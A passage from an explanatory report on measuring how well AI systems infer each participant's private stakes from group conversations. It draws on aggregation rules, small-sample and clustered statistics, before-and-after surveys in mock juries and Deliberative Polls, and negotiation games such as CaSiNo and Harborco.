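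C has fewer items because testers often write questions about what people said, and C said little. Asking the same questions about everyone makes the pooled score equal the equal-weight mean. Testers can also weight people by how much they talk without meaning to. If they score the system on every utterance, someone who speaks 40 times counts ten times as much as someone who speaks four times.

Each speaker needs an individual score, even when averages are reported for categories such as men and women or native and non-native speakers, because accuracy can vary within a category. *Stairway to Fairness* (Rampisela, Maistro et al., 2025) gives an example from recommendation software in which two groups of users got equally good recommendations on average, but quality varied widely within each group.

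### Combining preferences and combining errors

Researchers who build recommendation software for groups have studied a similar-looking problem for more than 20 years. Their software has to combine several people's ratings into one choice. As Du (2026), in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, sets out, the *additive* rule picks the option with the highest total, which is also the option with the highest average. The *least-misery* rule picks the option whose lowest rating is highest. In the notation used here,

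$$o_{\text{add}} = \arg\max_o \sum_i s_i(o), \qquad o_{\text{misery}} = \arg\max_o \min_i s_i(o).$$

Masthoff has three television viewers rate clips from 1 to 10. They give one clip 10, 1 and 10, and another 4, 9 and 5. The additive rule picks the first clip (21 points to 18), and the least-misery rule picks the second, because its lowest rating is 4 rather than 1. When Masthoff asked people to choose clips for such a group, they used both kinds of reasoning. *Consensus vs. Dissent* (Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile, 2026) adapted the rule to how the group's ratings were spread, such as whether there was a lone dissenter or two camps. Of the methods compared, this one got the highest ratings for whether a group would agree on the choice.

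The equal-weight mean and the worst-speaker score have the same mathematical form as these rules, but they combine a system's accuracy for each person rather than what each person wants. A planner can follow a protective rule and still harm someone whose stake it has misread. By the note-taker's estimates, the worst-off person at the dental practice gains 1 point from moving to Friday, so the least-misery rule picks Friday. By the true stakes, Marta loses 9 points from the move, so the same rule picks Thursday.

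A participant can lose out even when the system infers every stake correctly. If Marta's stake were −4 and the system inferred that, the total for Friday would be +1 and the additive rule would still move the late opening.

Du gave GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus two people's ratings of five options, and all three models applied both rules perfectly when told which to use. When no rule was specified, they settled the trade-off themselves, recommending a single option in at least 93 per cent of the cases where the rules disagreed. Smaller models did less well in *The Pitfalls of Growing Group Complexity* (Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile, 2025), with 58 per cent of answers correct for least misery, the hardest rule.

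Both experiments supplied the ratings, so they can't show whether a model would have inferred them from a conversation. When a planner makes a bad choice, the tester can run it again with the true stakes. If the choice improves, misreading the stakes was at least part of the problem.

Masthoff's "average without misery" rule for group preferences averages the ratings but excludes any option that someone rates too low. A tester could apply the same idea to accuracy by comparing systems on their equal-weight mean but rejecting any that scores below, say, 50 per cent for too many participants.

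### Simple baselines

Chance is an easy baseline to beat. Chawla and colleagues also tested a model that used only the frequencies of common words, and it got 28 per cent of the orderings exactly right, compared with 16 per cent for guessing. Simple methods that don't model individuals are a better baseline. The table shows the absolute errors that the note-taker and three such methods would make about the move to Friday.

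| Method | Tom (true +3) | Priya (true +2) | Marta (true −9) | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The note-taker's estimates | 0 | 0 | 10 | 3.3 |
| The group's average, −1.3, for everyone | 4.3 | 3.3 | 7.7 | 5.1 |
| A guess from each role: 0, +2, −2 | 3 | 0 | 7 | 3.3 |
| The loudest speaker's stake, +3, for everyone | 0 | 1 | 12 | 4.3 |

Under the role guess, a late Friday is useful to a practice manager, a slight nuisance to a receptionist and neutral for a dentist. This guess is as accurate on average as the note-taker, which had the whole conversation. For Marta, both the role guess and the group average are more accurate than the note-taker.

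The group average is a demanding comparison because it uses the private forms. An easier comparison replaces each of the note-taker's estimates with their average, +2. This raises the mean error from 3.3 to 4, so the separate estimates contain some information about individuals.

A baseline that assumes everyone shares the loudest speaker's stakes works very well in a group that agrees. The tester should therefore compare the system with this baseline on the participants whose private answers differ from the loudest speaker's. If the system does no better than the baseline on those participants, it may be attributing the dominant person's view to everyone.

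### Small samples and the worst speaker

C's score of 1 out of 4 could easily have been different with another four questions. The usual textbook formula gives a 95 per cent confidence interval from −17 to 67 per cent, although accuracy can't be negative. In simulations by Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), reported in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, the textbook 95 per cent interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5 per cent of the time, even with 100 independent questions. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one for small samples. The Wilson interval for C runs from about 5 to 70 per cent.

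Another problem is that the worst-speaker score picks out whoever had the worst luck. Suppose a system reads everyone equally well, with a true accuracy of 75 per cent, and the tester asks four questions about each person. The worst-speaker score will average about 57 per cent in groups of three and about 47 per cent in groups of six, so the system will seem to treat people less equally in larger groups. With 40 questions per person, the average for groups of three rises to about 69 per cent.

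Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that this happens with many common measures of inequality between groups of people, including the gap between the best and worst scores. As a remedy, they measure the variance between groups and subtract the part that comes from sampling error:

$$\hat{V} = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k}(Y_k - \bar{Y})^2 - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \hat{\sigma}_k^2.$$

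Here $Y_k$ is the accuracy for group $k$, $\hat{\sigma}_k$ is its standard error and $K$ is the number of groups. The same formula works for individual speakers, but with four questions per speaker the standard errors are rough estimates.

The tester could also choose the person before looking at the scores, for example by taking the participant who spoke least in each of 100 meetings, and then average the system's accuracy for those 100 people. Because the choice doesn't depend on the scores, it doesn't lower the average by favoring people whose scores were low by chance. The average measures how well the system infers quiet participants' stakes, but it may miss people whose stakes the system gets wrong for other reasons.

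### Why the whole group is the unit

Scores for three people in one meeting aren't independent, because the people discuss the same topic in the same transcript and one mistake can cause several wrong answers. If the system attributes Tom's remark to Priya, for instance, it may get both people's stakes wrong.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, describes the same problem in reading tests with several questions about each passage. His solution adds a term to the usual standard error:

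$$SE_{\text{clustered}}^2 = SE^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_c\sum_i\sum_{j \neq i}(y_{ic} - \bar{y})(y_{jc} - \bar{y}),$$

where $y_{ic}$ is the score on item $i$ in conversation $c$, $\bar{y}$ is the mean score and $n$ is the number of items. When items from the same conversation tend to be right or wrong together, the extra term is positive and the uncertainty grows. On one reading test, the corrected standard error was three times the uncorrected one.

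A formula by the statistician Leslie Kish, which *GYROval* (2026) applies to tests of language models, gives a quick estimate of the loss. If each group supplies $\bar{n}$ items with an average correlation of $\rho$, the variance grows by a factor of

$$1 + \rho(\bar{n} - 1).$$

Suppose a test has 40 groups of three people, with five items per person and a correlation of 0.2 between items from the same group. The design effect is 3.8, so the 600 items provide about as much information as 158 independent ones.

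Resampling, or *bootstrapping*, is easier to apply to complicated scores. The tester draws 40 groups at random from the 40, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and keeps each group's participants and items together. The tester then calculates the score, repeats the process 10,000 times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the results. To compare two systems, the tester calculates the difference between their scores on the same groups each time, which cancels out some of the variation in how hard the groups are to read.

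Cui and Lin resampled whole dialogues in this way, and the software library *evalci* (2026) automates it. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) tests research ideas by comparing several pairs of proposals in each context. Resampling whole contexts in that test gave intervals 11 to 27 per cent wider than resampling single pairs, but did not change the order of the models.

Resampling groups affects only the estimate of uncertainty. As *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* (2026) points out, it doesn't change how much each item counts towards the score, so a pooled score still gives more weight to people with more items. It also doesn't remove the bias in a measure of inequality. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups on which a model performed equally well, and the ordinary bootstrap interval for the variance in performance between groups never contained the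 true value, zero. The interval for their corrected variance failed in the same way, because resampling adds its own noise. When they subtracted that noise too, the interval contained zero 99.7 per cent of the time.

All of this works best with many groups. *GYROval* cites a common rule of thumb of about 50 clusters, slightly more than the 47 groups of friends in the Japanese restaurant study. With fewer clusters, bootstrap intervals tend to be too narrow. Bowyer and colleagues got reliable intervals from small clustered samples only with a Bayesian model in which each cluster has its own accuracy, drawn from a shared distribution. A tester who can afford 200 more questions will usually reduce the uncertainty more by asking them about new groups than about the old ones.

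## Private surveys before and after a discussion

The most direct way to find out what members of a real group want is to ask each of them privately. A survey can record stakes that people already have and that no experimenter could assign, such as Marta's custody arrangement. Political scientists have for many years collected private answers before and after group discussions, and some of their data link each person's answers to what that person said in the discussion.

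### How the design works

The day before the meeting at the dental practice, a tester would ask Tom, Priya and Marta to each open a form on their own phone and rate the move to Friday from −10 to +10. After the meeting, they would answer the same question again, still in private. The tester would then match each form to a speaker in the transcript, which would put Marta's −9 next to the 13 words she spoke.

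The first survey records what each person had at stake before the discussion could influence them, so it is the right ground truth for a system that has to infer where people started. The second records their stakes at the end, which a summary or plan should reflect. Suppose Marta learns during the meeting that the late shift would finish at six, and her answer changes from −9 to −3. An estimate of −3 then matches the second survey but not the first, so the tester must tell the system whether to estimate stakes before or after the discussion.

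Matching each survey form to the right speaker matters as much as the answers on it. Without that match, a tester can check only whether the system got the group's average right. If the match is wrong, the system loses points for the tester's mistake. Matching is easy in a text chat, where every message carries an account name, but much harder with an old recording of six strangers round a table.

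### Voice and uptake in mock juries

*Race, Voice, and Authority in Discussion Groups* (Elder, Karpowitz and Mendelberg, 2025) uses recordings of that kind, which another research team made in Phoenix, Arizona, between 1999 and 2001 to study how juries set damages. Adults eligible for jury service watched a video about a company that had harmed someone, such as a manufacturer whose faulty safety cap let a five-year-old swallow most of a bottle of allergy pills. Each person privately recorded how severely to punish the company, either in dollars or on a scale from 0 to 8. The team then randomly assigned people to groups of six and gave each group up to 30 minutes to reach a unanimous decision. Usable transcripts exist for 407 groups, with 2,442 members.

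Participants answered privately again after the discussion, but on the other scale, so someone who had first written $500,000 now chose a number from 0 to 8. A tester could use the first answers as ground truth for where people started, but the second answers are much less useful for showing where they ended up, because nobody knows what each juror thought a 5 was worth in dollars.

The tapes did not identify the speakers, so research assistants matched voices to questionnaires, mainly by gender and by the punishment each speaker said they preferred. They linked 956 people. The analysis of individuals uses 767 of them, in the 147 groups where the assistants could attribute at least 80 per cent of the words. *Supplementary Materials for Race, Voice, and Authority in Discussion Groups* (2024) describes a check on 45 transcripts, in which two assistants working separately linked 83 per cent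 of the jurors to the same questionnaire.

The linking method is a problem for testing an AI on these data. The assistants recognised jurors largely by hearing them state the preference they had written down, so jurors who never stated it were presumably harder to link. An AI would probably do better on the linked jurors than on all jurors.

Elder and colleagues distinguish *voice* from *uptake*. Voice includes how much people speak and how often they name their own preferred punishment. Uptake is how often the rest of the group names that punishment. A program counted each time someone said a number that matched a juror's private answer. At least three-quarters of the linked jurors named their own figure at least once. The median juror did so once, and the mean was 2.2 times. Other members named a juror's figure a median of twice and a mean of 4.5 times, but for at least a quarter of the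 jurors, nobody else named it.

These counts are rough. "Six is far too harsh" counts as a mention of six, and if two jurors both wrote six, every mention counts for both. The program also missed or wrongly counted some mentions, with error rates of 5 to 15 per cent.

About 86 per cent of the participants were white, and Elder and colleagues had to combine everyone else into a single category, people of colour. White members spoke 141 more words on average, started speaking earlier, and more often spoke last and named their own figure. The gap in words remained after the researchers allowed for people's preferences, education and income, and it was no smaller in groups with two or more people of colour. The gap in naming one's own figure is less certain, because it shrank and could have been due to chance once the researchers allowed for how often each person named any figure.

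On average, other members named white people's figures no more often than those of people of colour. But people of colour whose answers were at least 3 points from the group's median had their figures named clearly less often than those whose answers were close to it. For white members, this distance made almost no difference. A stricter comparison matched people who disagreed with their group and had similar preferences and similar numbers of allies, but it included too few people to confirm or rule out a racial gap.

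### A preference that nobody hears

If a juror writes 7 on the form and never says anything that points to it, no reader can recover the 7 from the transcript except by guessing. Voice therefore sets part of the information ceiling. Suppose a proportion $v$ of participants state their preference, an ideal reader always gets those people right, and the reader's best guess about everyone else is right with probability $b$. The ceiling is then

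$$C = v + (1 - v)\,b.$$

In a hypothetical example, 80 per cent of one group and 60 per cent of another state their preference in the discussion, and guesses about everyone else are right 20 per cent of the time. The maximum accuracy is then 84 per cent for the first group and 68 per cent for the second, so even a system that read every stated preference correctly would show a 16-point gap. When a system is less accurate about people of colour, a tester should therefore compare its accuracy among only those people who stated their preference. Any gap that remains is more likely to be caused by the system.

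People who never name a figure may still give clues to the punishment they prefer. In the mock juries, people of colour used more words about harm and fairness, such as "suffer" and "wrong", which fits the harsher punishments they privately preferred. A good reader could infer something from a juror who keeps coming back to what the child went through, but would learn very little from the juror's race. People of colour averaged only about 0.3 points higher than white people on the 0-to-8 scale, while individual answers had a standard deviation of about 2.6.

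A quiet juror does not necessarily disagree with the group. In the mock juries, the median dissenter (someone at least 1.5 points from the group's average) spoke about twice as much as the median non-dissenter.

### Deliberative Polling

In a *Deliberative Poll*, a format that the political scientist James Fishkin developed, people answer a private survey, read balanced briefing material, discuss the issues in small groups, question a panel of experts and then answer the survey again. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) linked transcripts to survey answers for one such event, held over a weekend in 2021. The participants were young Americans, most of them recruited through colleges, who discussed subjects such as a wealth tax and electing the president by popular vote. The event's online platform ran a queue of speakers and logged who spoke, so nobody had to identify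 voices from a recording.

The linked data cover 617 people in 116 small groups. Eight survey questions match the proposals the groups discussed, and people answered each on a scale from 0 to 10 or chose "no opinion". On average, 28 per cent of a group's members made no statement about a given proposal.

In *Do the More Advantaged Dominate Deliberation?*, Kim (2025) examined who spoke at the same event. On the first day, 61 of 589 people never spoke, and on the second day, 39 of 544 never did. Complete silence was much rarer than silence about a particular proposal, so a tester who checks only whether someone spoke will overestimate how much the transcript contains about that person's views.

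Men spoke 34 per cent longer than women on the first day and 54 per cent longer on the second. White participants spoke 22 and 27 per cent longer than people of colour on the two days respectively, and people with a degree or in postgraduate study spoke 30 and 54 per cent longer than those still studying for a bachelor's degree. People with less education than the bachelor's students were more likely not to speak at all on the first day, but on the second day those who spoke did so for longer than the bachelor's students. Gender, race and education together explained only 2 or 3 per cent of the variation in speaking time, so they are a poor substitute for measuring how long each person speaks.

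People who talked more did not reliably persuade the others. Depending on how Kim defined social advantage, groups moved towards the advantaged members' initial views in 48 to 58 per cent of cases, which is close to chance. Kim also measured how far each person's initial view was from those of the most expressive members of the group. On six of the eight proposals, this distance had no clear independent effect on people's final answers. People moved towards the expressive members on one of the other two proposals and away from them on the other. An AI that assumes the group ended up agreeing with its most expressive members would often be wrong.

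Both studies used AI to process the transcripts. Kim used DeliBERT, a program that picks out arguments for and against a proposal. Goyal and colleagues had GPT-4o label 6,232 statements as opposing, neutral or supportive, and checked 40 of the labels against those of four graduate students. All four students agreed on only 15 of these. In 94 per cent of comparisons, GPT-4o was at least as close to the average of three students as the fourth student was, although most of these were ties. This is evidence that GPT-4o can judge which side a statement supports, but not that the label matches what the speaker privately thought. The researchers had the survey answers needed to check this, but used the labels to study how whole groups changed.

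In groups where the statements were more supportive, the average answer moved further towards support. A one-point difference in the statements, on a three-point scale from opposing to supportive, went with a shift of 1.6 points on the survey's scale, or 1.2 points among people who had said nothing about the proposal. The tone of a discussion therefore gives some information about where its silent members end up, but tone alone gives no reason to expect one silent member to move differently from another in the same group.

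### When the group earns influence by agreeing

*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) used the before-and-after design. Its 879 participants, in groups of three, decided how to divide a real donation budget, $7,200 in total, among nine charities. In each of three rounds, participants privately split a budget among three of the charities, discussed it by text chat for five minutes, and then privately split it again. In the paper's example, a participant with the pseudonym Otter changes the split from 65, 25 and 10 per cent before the discussion to 40, 60 and 0 per cent after it.

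Otter may have changed their mind, or may just have gone along with the others. Participants knew that the more closely a group's final splits agreed, the more weight the group would have in the real payout. Suppose Otter's two partners have settled on 40, 60 and 0. If Otter still prefers 65, 25 and 10 and says so on the second form, the group's agreement falls and all three lose influence. Otter may get a result they like better by copying their partners. The second split therefore reflects both what participants prefer and what they are willing to go along with.

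Agreement after the chat was high, with a median of 91 out of 100 in the first round. A system could therefore predict the second splits well by finding the deal in the transcript and attributing it to all three people, without learning anything about each person. The first splits are a better record of private preference because they did not affect the payout. A tester could also add a question to the second form asking how each person would divide the money if the decision were theirs alone. Carrying out a few of those answers, chosen at random, would give people a reason to be honest.

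Every group had an AI facilitator in at least two of its three rounds. In their final splits, participants with one type of facilitator gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less than participants without a facilitator. Parisi and colleagues suggest that facilitators made unusual proposals more prominent by repeating them. If a company tests its facilitator's inferences about people against answers they give after the facilitator has taken part, the facilitator may have influenced those answers. The first survey avoids this problem too.

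Asking people whether they felt understood doesn't test whether the AI understood them. Many participants who preferred the facilitators praised them for including everyone, but turn-taking was no more equal with a facilitator than without one. When participants rated whether they had felt heard, the average was 4.4 out of 5 with either type of facilitator and 4.5 without one.

### The test that nobody ran

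None of these four studies tested whether an AI can infer an individual's private answers. Elder and colleagues counted numbers, Kim and Goyal's team used AI to label what people said, and Parisi's team used it to run discussions. All four have data that could support such a test, which would be simple to run. The tester would give a model the transcript without the surveys, ask it to estimate each participant's answer before the discussion, and compare each estimate with that person's survey. The tester should report results separately for people who spoke about the proposal and people who didn't, and the model would have to do better than guessing the average answer for everybody.

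In Su and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5 predicted people's private choices about as well without an hour-long interview as with it, so reading a discussion may not improve its predictions either. Elder and colleagues have published anonymised transcripts of the mock juries together with the private answers. A current model may have seen both in training, so a new set of discussions would be safer.

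### When the form is wrong

People may fill in a private form with what they think someone wants to see, so a system that infers their stakes correctly can be marked wrong. Elder and colleagues cite a study by White and Laird (2020), which found that Black Americans' answers were closer to average white opinion when a white interviewer questioned them in person. Answering on one's own phone removes the interviewer, but Marta may still understate her stake in case Priya sees the form. Asking more people doesn't help when they all misstate their stakes in the same direction. It is better to have someone outside the organisation collect the forms and to promise that no manager will see them.

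The first survey can also change what it is meant to measure. Answering it may make people feel committed to the number they wrote down, or make them think about the question for the first time. Goyal and colleagues have evidence of such effects from two larger Deliberative Polls, held with Meta in 2022 and 2023, whose control groups took both surveys without any discussion. In 2022, the control group's answers became less spread out on 69 of 71 questions, and variance typically fell by 7 per cent. Answering the first survey may have been part of the cause.

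The first survey can also change what people say in the discussion. The mock jurors often began by going round the table to state the preferences they had just recorded. The form had given each of them a figure to announce, which people in an ordinary meeting may not have. A system that infers stakes well from such transcripts may therefore do worse on meetings with no survey beforehand. To measure the effect, a tester could give the first survey to a random half of the groups, then compare the two halves' discussions and answers to the second survey.

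The tester needs to decide how to treat "no opinion" before scoring begins. In the 2021 event it made up 14.0 per cent of answers before the discussion and 3.2 per cent after. Goyal and colleagues and Kim both treated these answers as missing, which is reasonable when the aim is to measure how numbers change. In a test of inference, leaving them out removes people who hadn't made up their minds, and a system may most often attribute views to these people that they don't hold. Recording the answers as 5, the middle of the scale, would be worse, because someone who has weighed a wealth tax and chosen the middle is different from someone who has never thought about it. The tester can keep "no opinion" as a separate answer and give the system credit for predicting it.

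### Random error and the limit it sets

Even honest people with settled views don't answer identically every time. They misread a question, or waver between 6 and 7. Let $T$ be a person's true attitude and $E$ a random error unrelated to it, so that the answer on the form is $X = T + E$. The *reliability* of the question is the share of the variance in the answers that comes from true attitudes:

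$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_X^2}.$$

Now imagine a reader who knows everyone's true attitude exactly. The correlation between that knowledge and the answers on the form is

$$\text{corr}(T, X) = \frac{\text{Cov}(T,\, T + E)}{\sigma_T\,\sigma_X} = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T\,\sigma_X} = \frac{\sigma_T}{\sigma_X} = \sqrt{\text{reliability}}.$$

If the survey answers have a reliability of 0.81, they correlate at 0.9 with people's true attitudes. Even perfect estimates of those attitudes can't be expected to correlate more highly with the answers, because the remaining variation in the answers is noise. A system whose estimates correlate at 0.72 with the answers would correlate at about 0.8 with the true attitudes (0.72 divided by 0.9), provided its errors are unrelated to the errors in the answers.

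Participants may understate their stakes even in a private survey. If a participant plays down her stake both in the meeting and on the survey, a system that accepts what she says will match her survey answers better than one that correctly infers her actual stake. A high correlation with the survey would then partly reflect how well the system predicts what people are willing to admit.

A tester can estimate reliability by asking the same question twice and correlating the answers. If true attitudes stay the same and the errors are independent, that correlation equals the reliability. The control groups in the two Meta events come close to this design. Goyal and colleagues don't report the correlation, but it can be estimated from how much extreme answers moved back towards the middle and how the variance changed. For a typical question, it comes to roughly 0.4 in 2022 and 0.5 in 2023. If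 all the movement was error, estimates that matched true attitudes perfectly would correlate with the answers at only about 0.6 in 2022 and 0.7 in 2023.

Some of those people may have changed their minds between the surveys, which would mean the questions were more reliable than this suggests. The topics were also remote from most people's lives, such as who should moderate virtual-reality spaces. Marta would probably give much the same answer about her Fridays if asked twice. But a tester who treats a single answer about a remote policy as the exact truth will count much of the noise in people's answers as the system's error.

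Asking several questions about the same concern reduces the problem, because random errors partly cancel out. With $k$ equally good questions, each with reliability $r$, the reliability of their average is

$$\frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}.$$

Four survey questions with a reliability of 0.5 each have a combined reliability of 0.8. If an AI inferred every participant's stakes perfectly, its expected correlation with the survey answers would rise from 0.71 for one question to 0.89 for all four combined.

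## Negotiation games with assigned payoffs

Tact, forgetfulness and random error distort survey answers. An experimenter can avoid most of these problems by running a game and assigning players their preferences instead of asking about them. The experimenter pays each player according to a private payoff table, which records exactly what that player stood to gain, at least in money.

### How payment creates a preference

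The economist Vernon Smith, who shared the Nobel Prize in 2002 for his laboratory experiments, set out the theory behind this method in 1976 and called it induced value. Suppose outcome $o$ pays player $i$ the amount $\pi_i(o)$, and the player values money according to some function $u_i$ that nobody else can see. The player's value for the outcome is

$$s_i(o) = u_i\big(\pi_i(o)\big).$$

If $u_i$ always rises with money, the player prefers whichever outcome pays more, whatever the exact shape of $u_i$. The experimenter can therefore tell how the player ranks the outcomes without knowing anything else about that player.

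The method depends on three conditions. Players must always want more of the reward, which is why experimenters use money rather than chocolate. The reward must depend on the outcome, because a flat fee of $10 for taking part gives nobody a reason to prefer one deal to another. It must also outweigh the player's other motives, such as boredom, spite or a wish to look generous. Smith later added that players should see only their own payoffs, since someone who knows what the others will earn may start to care about fairness. The angry KODIS disputes probably broke the third condition, since some people may have turned down deals that paid more than leaving.

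In an invented game, three players belong to a band that shares a rehearsal room. They must agree on an evening, whether the drums stay in the room, and whether to pay for heating. Each player sees only one column of this table.

| | Ravi | Lena | Omar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | $6 | $0 | $1 |
| Thursday | $0 | $2 | $0 |
| Drums stay | $2 | $0 | $5 |
| Drums go home | $0 | $7 | $0 |
| Heating on | $1 | $1 | $0 |
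| Heating off | $0 | $0 | $3 |
| No deal | $3.50 | $3.50 | $3.50 |

They choose Monday, with the drums taken home and the heating off. This pays Ravi $6, Lena $7 and Omar $4, and it is the only one of the eight possible deals that pays everyone more than walking away.

The tester now gives an AI system the transcript without the table and marks its answers against the table's columns. Omar's priority ordering is drums, heating, evening, because the choices on those issues change his pay by $5, $3 and $1, which are also his weights. His walk-away point is $3.50, so a system should predict that he would refuse the same deal with the heating on, which pays him $1. The table gives the right answer for all eight deals, including any that nobody mentioned, so the tester can run the new-option test without asking the players more questions.

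Dollars also put the participants' payoffs on a common scale. Compared with walking away, Lena gained $3.50 from the deal and Omar gained 50 cents. A summary in which all three did well is wrong about Omar, even if he agreed cheerfully.

### CaSiNo: food, water and firewood

CaSiNo applies the method to 1,030 text negotiations between two people, who play campsite neighbours dividing three packages each of food, water and firewood. Each player receives a random order of priority for the three items. A package of the player's top item is worth 5 points, the middle item 4 and the last item 3, so someone who got everything would score 36.

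Players also think up reasons, from their own experience of life, why they would need each item. A player whose top item is water might say "We like to go on runs". The preference is artificial, but a reader has to follow ordinary hints to find it. Offers are evidence too, since someone who asks for two packages of food and one of water probably values food more. (Other researchers have since added human labels to CaSiNo and translated it.)

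Chawla and colleagues trained their 2022 model to score each item and rank the items by score. Training penalised the model whenever the more important item in a pair did not outscore the other by at least 0.3. The best version got the full ordering right 64 per cent of the time when given five messages from the other player. It did better when the two players' priorities clashed (69 per cent) than when they were compatible (60 per cent). Players with clashing priorities tend to state more preferences and make more offers, so stakes may be harder to infer in a group that gets on well.

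The model also made mistakes when players gave up something important out of sympathy for their partner. The human expert who read the same dialogues found these cases easier. The note-taker at the dental practice made a similar mistake about Marta.

A mediator needs to learn people's priorities while there is still time to use them. Chawla and colleagues therefore stopped each transcript after every one of the partner's first five messages and asked for the ordering each time. Their *k-penalty* score gives the most weight to the earliest answers. If $A_k$ is the accuracy after $k$ messages,

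$$A_{\text{k-penalty}} = \frac{5A_1 + 4A_2 + 3A_3 + 2A_4 + A_5}{15}.$$

Higher scores are better, despite the metric's name. A system whose accuracy rises from 20 to 60 per cent in steps of 10 scores 33, while one that stays at 40 per cent scores 40, although both average 40 per cent.

In 2026, Cui and Lin used this score to compare the 2022 model with two newer ones. They gave Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), instructions but no special training. They *fine-tuned*, or further trained, a smaller Llama with 8 billion parameters on CaSiNo dialogues and their correct orderings.

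| Reader | Full ordering right, k-penalty | Top item right, k-penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 17% | 34% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters, prompted | 37% | 63% |
| Chawla and colleagues' 2022 model | 49% | 70% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned | 54% | 76% |

Training on the task mattered more than model size. But Llama 3.3 came out in December 2024, so its 37 per cent is weak evidence of what a current model could do from instructions alone. Cui and Lin also tested Llama 3.3 on only one set of 150 dialogues, whereas the other scores are averages over five sets.

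They built a separate Bayesian system that keeps a probability for each of the six orderings. It starts with 1/6 for each, and a language model then scores how compatible the conversation is with each ordering $\theta$. If $L_t(\theta)$ is that score after turn $t$, the new probability is

$$p_t(\theta) = \frac{L_t(\theta)\,p_{t-1}(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} L_t(\theta')\,p_{t-1}(\theta')}.$$

Suppose the remark about running makes each of the two orderings that rank water first three times as likely as each of the other four. Each of the two then has a probability of 3/10, and the chance that water ranks first rises from 33 to 60 per cent.

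Cui and Lin judged this system by its Brier score, so it is not in the table. It scored 0.085, where lower is better and an uninformed guess scores 0.139. A keyword search scored 0.134, barely better than an uninformed guess. They got probabilities from Llama 3.3 by asking it five times and counting the votes, which produced a score of 0.194. Five votes are a crude measure of confidence, though, since a model that gives the same answer five times counts as certain.

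The system worked only when the language model reread the whole conversation at every turn. When the model scored just the newest message, it picked the right ordering 13 per cent of the time, less often than random guessing would. A message such as "okay, two then" is hard to interpret without the offer it answers.

### Harborco and its replications

Harborco is a six-party classroom game that Lawrence Susskind described in 1985. Sahar Abdelnabi and colleagues turned it into a test for language models in *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (2024). The company SportCo wants to build a sports complex by the sea, and the parties negotiate over the site, the ecological damage, union hiring, federal funding and compensation for nearby cities. Each issue has three to five options, which makes 720 possible deals.

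Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026) give the full payoffs for the version they used in *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation*. This table shows the most points each party can get from each issue and the minimum total that party needs.

| Party | Site | Ecology | Hiring | Funding | Compensation | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SportCo | 14 | 11 | 17 | 35 | 23 | 53 |
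| Department of Tourism | 11 | 25 | 9 | 40 | 15 | 70 |
| Environmental League | 45 | 55 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 45 |
| Local Labour Union | 20 | 0 | 42 | 30 | 8 | 50 |
| Other Cities | 10 | 0 | 12 | 18 | 60 | 50 |
| Mayor | 14 | 12 | 24 | 40 | 10 | 55 |

Abdelnabi's team presented the benchmark as a test of cooperation and negotiation among language models. In the game, SportCo proposes the first deal and, after 24 rounds of talk, the last one. A deal passes if at least five parties reach their minimum, including SportCo and the Department of Tourism, which both have a veto. A high success rate may not show that the models worked out what the other parties needed.

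García, Hájková and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, had one model play the negotiation game SportCo alone, with no messages from anyone. GPT-4o mini found a deal acceptable to at least five parties in 90 per cent of runs when it answered once on its own, and in 80 per cent when six copies negotiated. The group version had only ten runs, so the difference means little, but conversation clearly wasn't necessary to find such a deal.

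Readers can infer much about the parties' stakes from the rules of the game alone. The Environmental League's name makes it easy to guess that it wants to protect the coast, and the description of the ecology issue mentions its worries about dolphins and sea lions. The lone SportCo player is, in effect, a reader who gets only names and roles, and whose accuracy is the baseline for any test of inference. A game designed to test inference should give its parties neutral names and assign the payoffs at random, as CaSiNo does.

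The software also accepts a deal on a party's behalf whenever the deal reaches that party's minimum, instead of letting the party vote. The other five parties can therefore influence the result only by changing SportCo's final proposal.

Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, found that the ranking of models depended on the game. Mistral-Small reached a deal for at least five parties in 80 per cent of runs on the original game, close to Qwen2.5-72B's 85 per cent. On another of the benchmark's games, Mistral-Small never reached such a deal, while Qwen2.5-72B did in 80 per cent of runs. GPT-4o mini's score on the original game ranged from 5 to 65 per cent, depending on which reasoning steps the prompt asked for.

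They also tried a simple program in which each party in turn alters the current deal until its own minimum is met. The program uses no language, and it beat GPT-4o mini on all four games they ran it on. Two models derived from DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in 90 and 95 per cent of runs on the original game, so that game leaves little room to measure further progress on five-party deals.

A fault in the original software matters even more for testing inference. When a model omitted the marks that separate its private notes from its public message, the software sent the notes to everyone. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues traced most of the reported leaks of private information to this fault. A system tested on such a transcript may score well by reading the answers in the leaked notes rather than inferring them.

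### Estimating six parties' preferences from their talk

Konishi and colleagues asked a model to estimate the parties' payoffs, which neither replication did. They used GPT-4.1 for all six parties and scored SportCo's estimates of the other five parties' payoffs. Their method has four steps.

1. List the possible preferences. There are 120 ways to rank five issues and 720 combinations of simple patterns for the options within them, such as "the more compensation, the better". Each hypothesis $h$ pairs a ranking with a combination of patterns.
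2. Turn talk into signals. GPT-4.1 reads the messages and records what each party seems to prefer or oppose, which may be an issue, an option, or one of these over another.
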